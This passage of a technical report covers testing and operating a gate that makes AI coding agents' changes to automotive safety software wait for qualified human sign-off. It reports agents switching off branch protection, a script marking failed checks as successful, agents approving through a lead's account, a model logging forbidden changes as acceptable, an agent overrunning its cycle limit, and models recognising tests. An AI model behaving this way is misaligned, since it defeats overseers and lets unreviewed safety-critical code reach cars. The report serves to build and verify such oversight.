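| The connection fails between approval and release | The item stays blocked until the gate has checked it again |
| The gate server restarts during a release | The release and its log entry both exist, or neither does |

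The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) instead allows an AI agent's action if the gate itself crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may suit tasks in which a delay does more harm than an occasional error, but it does not suit an ASIL D item, which can wait until the server is back.

The most thorough published example is *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026). It tests a system that decides whether an AI agent may perform an action and must record each decision before giving its answer. Shaw subjected the system to 13 kinds of fault, including a database crash, a broken network connection and full storage. The test included five runs for each fault and five without any, covering 155,946 requests in total. A separate program kept its own list of the answers it received, compared that list with the log, and found a record for every answer.

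Shaw then deliberately weakened the database so that it confirmed entries before saving them to disk. When the database crashed, seven confirmed decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each run. The log's hash chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest and the remaining chain was intact. A carmaker that checks only the hash chain would miss the same loss. It should also compare the log with an independent record, such as the signed receipts that the gate sends to reviewers, and run the test once on a deliberately weakened system to confirm that it can detect a missing approval.

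Recovery needs testing too. In Shaw's experiment, 45 requests caught in a network failure entered the log after the connection returned, although the program that sent them had never received an answer. An approval delayed this way might reach a review gate after the author has submitted a new version, and the gate must apply it only to the version the reviewer signed. The test should also confirm that sound items can pass again once the fault ends, without an administrator having to repair anything.

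### Trials with the real AI tool

Scripted tests cover only the actions that engineers thought of. To see what the AI tool does in practice, the company can give it realistic tasks in a copy of the project. The copy should have the same gate settings as the original. It should also have its own accounts, keys and shared code, and no connection to the real project, so that no unreviewed change reaches a car if the gate fails during the test.

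| Trial | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The tool completes an ordinary task in the torque monitor | The change stays in the working copy and waits for review |
| No qualified reviewer is available | The item keeps waiting, and only the gate service has written to the shared code |
| A reviewer rejects the change | The revised version goes back to the same reviewer |
| One task affects both QM and ASIL D files | The whole change counts as ASIL D |
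| A task requires a new trace link that lowers an item's ASIL | A person signs for the lower level before it takes effect |
| The tool resumes a task after an interruption | The log still names the person who instructed it |

After each trial, a conventional program should compare the files, permissions and log with their earlier state. The tool's own account of what it did is not sufficient evidence, as Abdo and Brom (2026) found in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, a study of their own projects. Almost every control in their workflow was an instruction to the AI model it was supposed to constrain. After each group of tasks, the model compared the project's files with a list of permitted changes and was supposed to stop if it found any others. It reported unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped only four times. In other cases it recorded such changes as acceptable. Most of the 11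 came from requests Abdo and Brom made during the work or from other programs, so the model was not usually exceeding its task, but it still failed to follow the rule about stopping.

Abdo and Brom also cite an experiment by Dhruv and colleagues in which AI agents worked in repeated cycles. When only the prompt stated the 30-cycle limit, one agent ran for 67 cycles. In both studies, the controls depended on a model following instructions, so trials of a gate should show whether it holds when the model doesn't follow them.

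An AI model that supplies one of the automated checks needs its own test. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) suggests running the model several times on the original input and several times on a version without the property it should judge. If the scores stay the same, the model is ignoring that property. For the torque monitor, a tester could delete the time limit from the requirement and see whether the AI checker's verdict changes. The researchers' own test took 40 model calls. They also found that their company's gateway silently dropped a setting their check depended on.

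### What a run without failures can support

Even if every trial succeeds, the true failure rate may be above zero. Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of failing and the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper bound |
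|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the exact minimum is 29, 299 or 2,995 trials for a bound of 10%, 1% or 0.1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that ten clean trials cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. If one of 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team should find the cause, correct it and start counting again.

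This calculation applies to behaviour that varies from trial to trial. The decision function always gives the same result for the same input, so repeating one of its tests 300 times adds no evidence. Engineers can instead test every combination of its inputs, which gives much stronger evidence than any number of random trials.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the AI tool tries to approve its own work. Suppose it tries in 12 of 300 trials and the gate refuses every time. The 300 trials support an upper bound of about 1% on the share of tasks that end in an unapproved release. But the upper bound on the chance that the gate accepts such an attempt is 22%, because only 12 trials tested it. If the tool never tried, the trials would provide no evidence of how the gate responds. The company should therefore report attempts and refusals separately, and rely on the scripted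 matrix to show that the gate refuses AI accounts.

### Why AI trials are not independent

Three hundred trials of one AI model usually contain less information than 300 independent trials. The model, instructions and project are the same each time, so a weakness that appears in one trial is likely to appear in similar ones. A standard correction uses the number of trials per task, *m*, and the correlation between trials of the same task, *ρ*:

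effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If a company runs ten tasks 30 times each and the correlation between trials of the same task is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19 independent ones (300 ÷ 15.5), and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 1%. If repeated trials of a task always gave the same result, the 300 trials would be worth only ten, with a bound of 26%. Running 300 different tasks once each is therefore better than repeating a few tasks.

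*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) first reported an upper bound of 2.7% on the failure rate, based on 141 trials with no failures. But the trials came from only a few configurations, and allowing for this raised the bound to between 8.8% and 41.7%, depending on the assumed correlation between trials. The researchers withdrew their claim of greater precision.

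Fault injection has a similar problem. Shaw's system returned 125,112 decisions without a missing record, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.0024% if the decisions were independent. Shaw rejects this calculation because the risk is concentrated when a fault begins or ends, and instead counts each fault as one event. Apart from the repeated crashes of the decision service, each kind of fault occurred only five times. By the formula above, five events without a missing record rule out only failure rates above 45%.

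A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a model that infers it is under evaluation and follows a single policy throughout. The results would then mostly be evidence about that policy, and running more trials would help little. The copied project should therefore look like ordinary work, with realistic file names, histories and tasks, though this cannot guarantee that the model will behave the same way on the real project.

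Any bound also applies only to the kinds of task in the trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false approvals by an AI evaluation system across 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false approval rate. The paper states that this is no guarantee for unseen classes of component. Trials on motor control code are likewise weak evidence of how the tool handles a hazard analysis.

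These limits make it impractical to demonstrate very low failure rates. The earlier torque monitor example required 300,000 clean results, far more than most companies could collect for each model version. The main evidence for the gate therefore has to come from access rights and exhaustive testing of the decision function, with trials of the AI tool used to find unexpected behaviour.

### When to repeat the tests

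A new model version can behave differently even if its name and price stay the same, so earlier trials no longer support a bound for it. The same is true of new instructions, tools or access to documents. Tan applies this to statistical gates, which need recalibration after a material change to the AI generator. Changes that affect the gate but not the model call for different tests.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
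|---|---|
| AI model, instructions, settings or tools | Trials with the AI tool, and tests of any AI checker that changed |
| Decision function | Matrix, extra cases, mutation testing and model checking |
| Route into the shared code | Matrix and the search for paths without a reviewer |
| Identity service, database, log or network | Fault injection |
| Authority register | Extra cases on authority and independence |
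| Code host's features or settings | Matrix, using the real account types |

The company does not control when some of these changes happen. In September 2026, for example, GitHub added an option to count its own AI's approvals. A nightly job that runs the matrix in the copied project would show whether a platform update had changed any case's result. The copy's settings have to match the real project's, so the job should compare them first.

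### Checks in operation

Tests before deployment cannot show whether the gate has kept working since, so the company also has to compare what it released with the approval records. The check should start from the files in the release's baseline, which is the exact set of versions it contains, because a check that started from the approval records would miss any item without one. The small verification program described earlier makes this comparison before a release. Someone outside the project should run it again after the release, with a separate copy of the records.

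Suppose a baseline contains 412 high-ASIL items, and 409 have matching approvals. One has an approval for an older version, and two have no approval record. The team should stop using that baseline, have the three items reviewed, and find out how they got past the gate. It also has to check earlier baselines for items that got through the same way.

Manji carried out such a comparison at Bashi AI, where AI agents did most of the development work. For each merge, a program looked for an approval from someone other than the author and a successful automated check. Both had to apply to the exact version merged and come before the merge. The program read every run of each check, so that a later success could not hide an earlier failure. Checking 786 merges took about a thousand read-only queries, few enough to run on a schedule.

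While the approval rule was in force, 24 of the 332 merges not made by automatic update programs failed this test. Agents switched the protection off for individual merges, a script recorded failed checks as successful, and one agent combined a series of changes on unprotected branches. The code host's own rules did not prevent any of this because they were off or did not apply at the time.

If the comparison checks only account names, it will also accept approvals that an AI agent submitted through a person's account. In the last two weeks of the study, all 263 merges into the main branch had a valid approval on record, but for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The records did not show whether the lead had made the decision or left it to the agent. The gate in this reference requires a separate account for each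 AI tool and a signature made with a physical key, and the comparison has to verify that signature.

Bashi AI's experience also shows why the company needs alerts when someone changes a setting. Agents turned the protection off around individual merges and then on again, so a daily comparison of settings could have found nothing wrong. The alert should come from the platform's record of events, and it should go to someone who cannot change the settings. It should cover at least the following:

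- someone switches off a protection rule or adds an exemption to it
- an account gains the right to write to the shared code or to approve items
- someone changes the authority register, the list of required checks or the files that define automated workflows
- the log stops receiving entries, or its latest hash no longer matches the copy held by the assessor

The company should confirm that its subscription includes the event records it needs. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not give access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct earlier settings from change notes and the agents' saved sessions.

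### Evidence for the assessor

An assessor must be able to trace each property to its tests and each result to a particular version of the gate. The following evidence would support that.

| Evidence | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Properties | The full list, with the tests that cover each one |
| Matrix and extra cases | Expected and actual results, with the matching log entries |
| Mutation testing | Each altered rule, the test that caught it, and a reason for accepting any survivor |
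| Model checking | The model, the properties checked, any counterexamples and the corrections made |
| Fault injection | Each fault, the gate's response, its recovery, and the result on the weakened system |
| Trials with the AI tool | Model version, instructions, settings, number of different tasks, attempts, refusals and the upper bound with its assumptions |
| Operation | Comparisons for every released baseline, changes to settings, alerts and the response to each |
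| Test conditions | Versions of the gate and platform, dates, and who ran the tests |
| Failures | Every failure found, its cause, the correction and the repeated test |

The record of failures is especially useful. If a new gate passes every test at the first attempt, the gate may be very good or the tests may be weak, and the mutation results help the assessor judge which is more likely. People who did not build the gate should run at least part of the test programme.

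The assessor can also test the evidence by choosing ten high-ASIL files from a released car's software and asking the team to show the approval for the exact version of each one. A few cases from the matrix are worth repeating while the assessor watches, including one with the identity service switched off in the copied project.

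## Whether the reviewers catch the errors

The gate records that Rossi touched a security key and signed version 4 of the torque monitor, but not whether Rossi noticed that the monitor takes 500 milliseconds to cut the torque instead of the required 50. The value of the signature depends on how often a qualified person finds an error in plausible work that has already passed automated checks. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI-written work at ASIL C or D. The closest experiments tested programmers and doctors, and both groups missed many errors.

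### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the visible checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the checks. Silent defects matter most for a gate because the software sends back failed items before a reviewer sees them.

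The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
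| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

Most of the losses came from checks that were too general. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Likewise, a reviewer of the torque monitor can rerun a test and see the motor switch off without learning whether it switches off soon enough.

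More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This supports basing the authority register on competence in the work rather than on experience with AI agents.

Qualified safety engineers would probably do better than these participants, one of whom admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. The gate also requires an independent reviewer, whereas the participants checked work they had requested themselves. But real changes are larger and harder to understand than a single Python function. The experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the problem is due to AI.

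A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking an agent's work. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Reviewing with the AI's opinion in view

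Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less carefully for what it missed. The best-known test of this in code review is two years old and used GPT-4. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some reviewers worked alone, some started from a GPT-4 review, and some started from a review listing every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

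| Starting point | Planted issues found | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | Median 50% | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4 review | Median 50% | 42 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 50 minutes |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept all of these and still found 50% of the rest, they would have found about 71% in total (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50). Instead, they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on and found few other planted issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited a controlled study with these findings as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

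Current models would find more than GPT-4 did, which raises the total but could also make reviewers less inclined to search for the rest.

Wrong advice does more damage than incomplete advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they do not predict error rates in practice because the "AI" was simulated and wrong unusually often.

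People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That is a concern for hazard ratings, because a reviewer has no quick way to test whether 98% or 99% of drivers could avoid a pedestrian, whereas they can test whether code cuts the torque in 50 milliseconds.

### Fatigue, lost skill and workload

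Careful reviewers may become less careful over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than people can read closely, and people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are least prepared when a rare failure needs their expertise. If developers train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

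This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 9% (1 of 11) when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades after a single success. But participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Some of that gain may come from practice, but it suggests that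 prompt feedback can improve reviewers, most of whom never learn what they missed.

Workload makes the problem worse. Developers spend a little over six hours a week on code review, according to an older figure in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026). Five reviewers with six hours each can handle 60 changes a week at 30 minutes per change. If AI tools triple the number of changes to 180, the reviewers must either cut each review to ten minutes or let the queue grow by 120 changes a week.

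Sending more items to people can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval requests from coding agents, reports that safety is highest when people see only some of the agent's actions, because each request uses some of their attention. This is a good argument for reserving signatures for ASIL C and D.

The choice of tool also affects how much people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that compares tools only by accuracy could therefore choose one that requires about a third more review.

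### Amazon's reviews in March 2026

Amazon added a human check when it doubted its existing ones, though the details are in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes.

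Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says none involved AI-written code, and it blames its own systems for letting one team's error spread too far. However, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before managers met to discuss the outages, according to the Financial Times.

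Sources agree more about a broader measure. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes stricter reviews and documentation for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to have two people review each change. The rule covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI had helped write them, much as a review gate covers all ASIL C and D items.

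The incidents need different remedies. NDTV reports that 6.3 million orders were lost in an outage on 5 March, after someone deployed a change without the formal approval process. Access rights can prevent that, but they would not have helped the engineer who believed the outdated wiki. A senior reviewer would have caught that mistake only by checking the advice against the live system.

The extra reviews also needed experienced people while Amazon was cutting staff. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier plan to require peer review of AI-generated changes at the company's cloud division. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October, while AI tools were increasing the amount of code to review. None of these reports gives error rates before and after the reset, so they cannot show whether the extra reviews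 worked.

### The competence-shadow model

In *The Competence Shadow*, independent researcher Umair Siddique offers a mathematical model of how an AI's draft can narrow an engineer's thinking. Siddique's examples are safety analyses such as lists of hazards, where the engineer has to notice what is missing. The model has four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
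| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of hazards that fit the AI's categories | 0.8 |
| Attention | Spends 70% of the effort checking the AI's findings, leaving 30% to look for others | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Drops some findings because the AI did not have them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Gets less time because the AI's draft was so quick | 0.6 |

The product of the first three values is *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Multiplying this by the time factor, *t* = 0.6, leaves the engineer with only about 10% of the normal ability to find what the AI missed.

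Siddique then compares four ways of working. A person alone finds a share *h* = 0.85 of the safety issues, and the AI alone finds *a* = 0.65.

| Way of working | Formula | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one person checks | *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h* | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their results | 1 − *r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)³ × (1 − *a*) | 88% |
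| The AI only formats and cross-references | *h* × (1 − *e* × *d*) | 84% |
| A person analyses first and the AI looks for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *v*) × *a* | 90% |

In the formula for separate work, *r* = 0.3 is the correlation between the analysts and *b* = 0.4 is the probability of a shared blind spot. For formatting, *e* = 0.03 is the chance that the AI's work strays into the analysis, and *d* = 0.5 is the share of issues this affects. When the person goes first, *c* = 0.7 is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the person accepts, and *v* = 0.3 measures how far the person's analysis narrows the AI's search.

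In Siddique's illustrative figures, people find fewer issues when checking an AI's draft than when working without AI (68% against 85%). Siddique chose the values to be plausible, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so they can't serve as evidence about a real team in a safety case.

The paper also has a numerical error that affects the decision to use AI drafts. Its formula for the break-even point, the AI capability at which checking a draft is as good as working alone, is:

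*a* = *h* × (1 − *s* × *t*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *t* × *h*)

With the assumed values this gives 0.85 × 0.8992 ÷ 0.9143, or about 0.84. The paper prints 0.74. A company whose AI tool found 78% of issues would pass the printed threshold, but the model predicts that its engineers would find only 80% with the tool's drafts, compared with 85% alone.

Time pressure matters more than the comparison suggests. Siddique includes it in the 68% for checking an AI draft but not in the 90% for a person who analyzes first, although the model's description includes it. If the person going first also had only 60% of the full time, *h* would fall to 0.51 and the result to 67%, slightly below the result for checking a draft. With full time for both, the results would be 90% for going first and 70% for checking a draft. Changing the order therefore helps only if managers protect the time for the first analysis.

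The formula for separate work also has a problem. With one person instead of three, it gives 84%, although that person finds 85% alone. This is impossible if the results are simply merged, so the assumed blind spots are too large to be consistent with the 85%.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues offers a rough check on this idea. Working alone, their developers found 50% of the planted issues, but they found only about 14% of those that GPT-4 had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). They kept roughly 28% of their normal ability, compared with 10% in Siddique's example. Using 28% in the model raises the result for checking a draft from 68% to 73%, still well below 85%. This calculation mixes averages with medians and code issues with hazards, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

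### Whether the person should always go first

A medical trial is evidence against always requiring reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and the others 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

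Siddique's model can fit this result because the AI in the trial was better than the doctors, scoring 87% on its own in the main results. If *h* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.87, the model gives 88% when the AI goes first and 86% when the person does. The trial's scores are not shares of issues found, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that the order matters most when the AI is weaker than the reviewer. For requirements, it is safer for now to assume that the AI is weaker, since the AI models that Shefa and colleagues tested missed more than half of the faults in a typical run.

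Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis tended to follow the doctor's answers, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. A gate should therefore give the AI checker the item without the reviewer's notes and compare the two sets of findings afterwards.

Reviewers may dislike having to review the work before they see an AI's review. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to start from the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

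### What a company can change

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the manual one. The gate software can enforce this by locking the AI checker's comments until the reviewer has saved some findings. When an AI also wrote the item, the reviewer can do part of the thinking before opening it:

| Item | What the reviewer records first |
|---|---|
| Hazard rating | Driving situations, with severity, exposure and controllability for each |
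| Requirement | An estimate of the limit, worked out from the safety goal |
| Code | Ways in which code could break the requirement, and a test for each |
| Test report | The cases that the requirement calls for |

This takes time, so it makes most sense for hazard ratings and safety requirements, where later tests are least likely to expose a mistake. For a renamed variable in the torque monitor, hiding the AI's comments is enough.

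Written reasons can also help if they are specific. "Reviewed, no issues" adds nothing to a signature, and a reviewer can ask a language model to write something longer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A gate could also ask which failure the reviewer looked for and what result would have revealed it. This question is aimed at the largest group of failures in the coding experiment, the 23 attempts with only general checks. No study here has tested whether such a question improves detection, so a company should treat it as a trial.

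A daily limit on reviews, after which remaining items wait, is easy to enforce, but there is no established safe number. The company can base the initial limit on how long a careful review takes, then lower it if reviewers find fewer known errors on busy days. The limit should also leave time for breaks and for some work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to preserve skill.

A minimum reading time is less useful. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but the longer average includes time spent on the repair. If a timer were imposed, reviewers would just learn to leave the page open.

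### Measuring detection with seeded defects

The company can test whether the review gate works by seeding known defects in the items under review. Mitchell and colleagues call these defects "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. The results also provide evidence for the tool error detection rating, which would otherwise lack it.

Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded defects. The detection rate is 80%, but 50 seeds leave considerable uncertainty. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of:

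(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 seeded errors. The company would need about 290 seeded errors before introducing an AI tool and 290 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

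These numbers are too small to be used to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the 50 seeds, each sees five. Someone who catches 80% in the long run will miss at least two about a quarter of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance and that people learn to satisfy the measure. It is better to report results for the whole group and give each reviewer private feedback.

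The choice of seeds can greatly change the measured catch rate. Success rates in the coding experiment ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The seeds should therefore resemble errors the company has found in real projects, such as wrong time limits, mixed-up units and missing driving situations, with separate results for each kind. They also have to pass the automated checks, because reviewers would not see them otherwise. Seeds should be rare enough that reviewers do not start hunting for them, because hunting would raise the measured rate above the rate in ordinary work.

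A seeded defect must never reach a car. The following arrangement uses parts of the gate already described:

1. An engineer outside the project puts one error into a copy of an item, and a second engineer confirms that it is an error.
2. The copy stays in a separate repository with no route into the shared code or approved documents. AI agents cannot read it.
3. The gate shows the copy to the reviewer like any other item. Its final recheck always fails, so even an approved copy ends up rejected.
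4. The software tells the reviewer about the seed as soon as it has stored the verdict, and marks the record so that nobody mistakes it for a real approval.
5. Before each release, the verification program compares every file with the hashes of the seeded copies. It blocks the release if it finds a match or cannot read the list.

The separate repository provides most of the protection, because a hash identifies only an exact copy of a file and would not detect a seeded line pasted into another document. Reviewers should know that the company uses seeds, but not when or where.

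### How many errors escape

An illustrative calculation can combine failures in routing, the gate and review. Suppose 1,000 high-ASIL items each contain one serious error, and wrong ASIL labels send 10.8% of them around the gate. SAFARI's models, with few-shot prompts, labelled ASIL C hazards as QM at that rate. The gate fails for 0.1% of the items it receives, about the upper bound that 3,000 trials without a failure would support. Reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the items they review, as in the seeding example.

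An error is stopped only if all three parts work:

share that escapes = 1 − (1 − 0.108) × (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.287

Of the 1,000 errors, 108 never reach the gate, about one passes through it undetected, and reviewers miss 178 of the rest, so about 29% escape. If people confirm the hazard ratings and reduce misrouting to 1%, the figure falls to about 21%. The next table shows the effect of making one part perfect.

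| | 10.8% misrouted | 1% misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| No part perfect | 28.7% | 20.9% |
| No misrouting | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| No gate failures | 28.6% | 20.8% |
| No errors missed in review | 10.9% | 1.1% |

Reviewers' misses cause the largest share of escapes in both columns, and nearly all of them once the routing is good. Further work on the gate's software would barely change the total. Whichever of routing and review has the higher failure rate always offers the larger possible gain, so misrouting would be the bigger problem at SAFARI's chain-of-thought rate of 39.2%. Even at 10.8%, misrouting may be worth fixing first, because confirming a few hundred hazard ratings takes much less work than improving every review.

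The total share of errors that escape is uncertain because the detection rate is uncertain. With 1% misrouted, the interval from the 50 seeded errors gives a total between 12% and 34%. If reviewers did no better than the participants in the coding experiment, the total would be 61%. A second reviewer who also caught 80%, independently of the first, would reduce it to 5%, but in practice two people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

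Later tests may still catch an error that the reviewers miss, but they are unlikely to expose a wrong time limit in a requirement.
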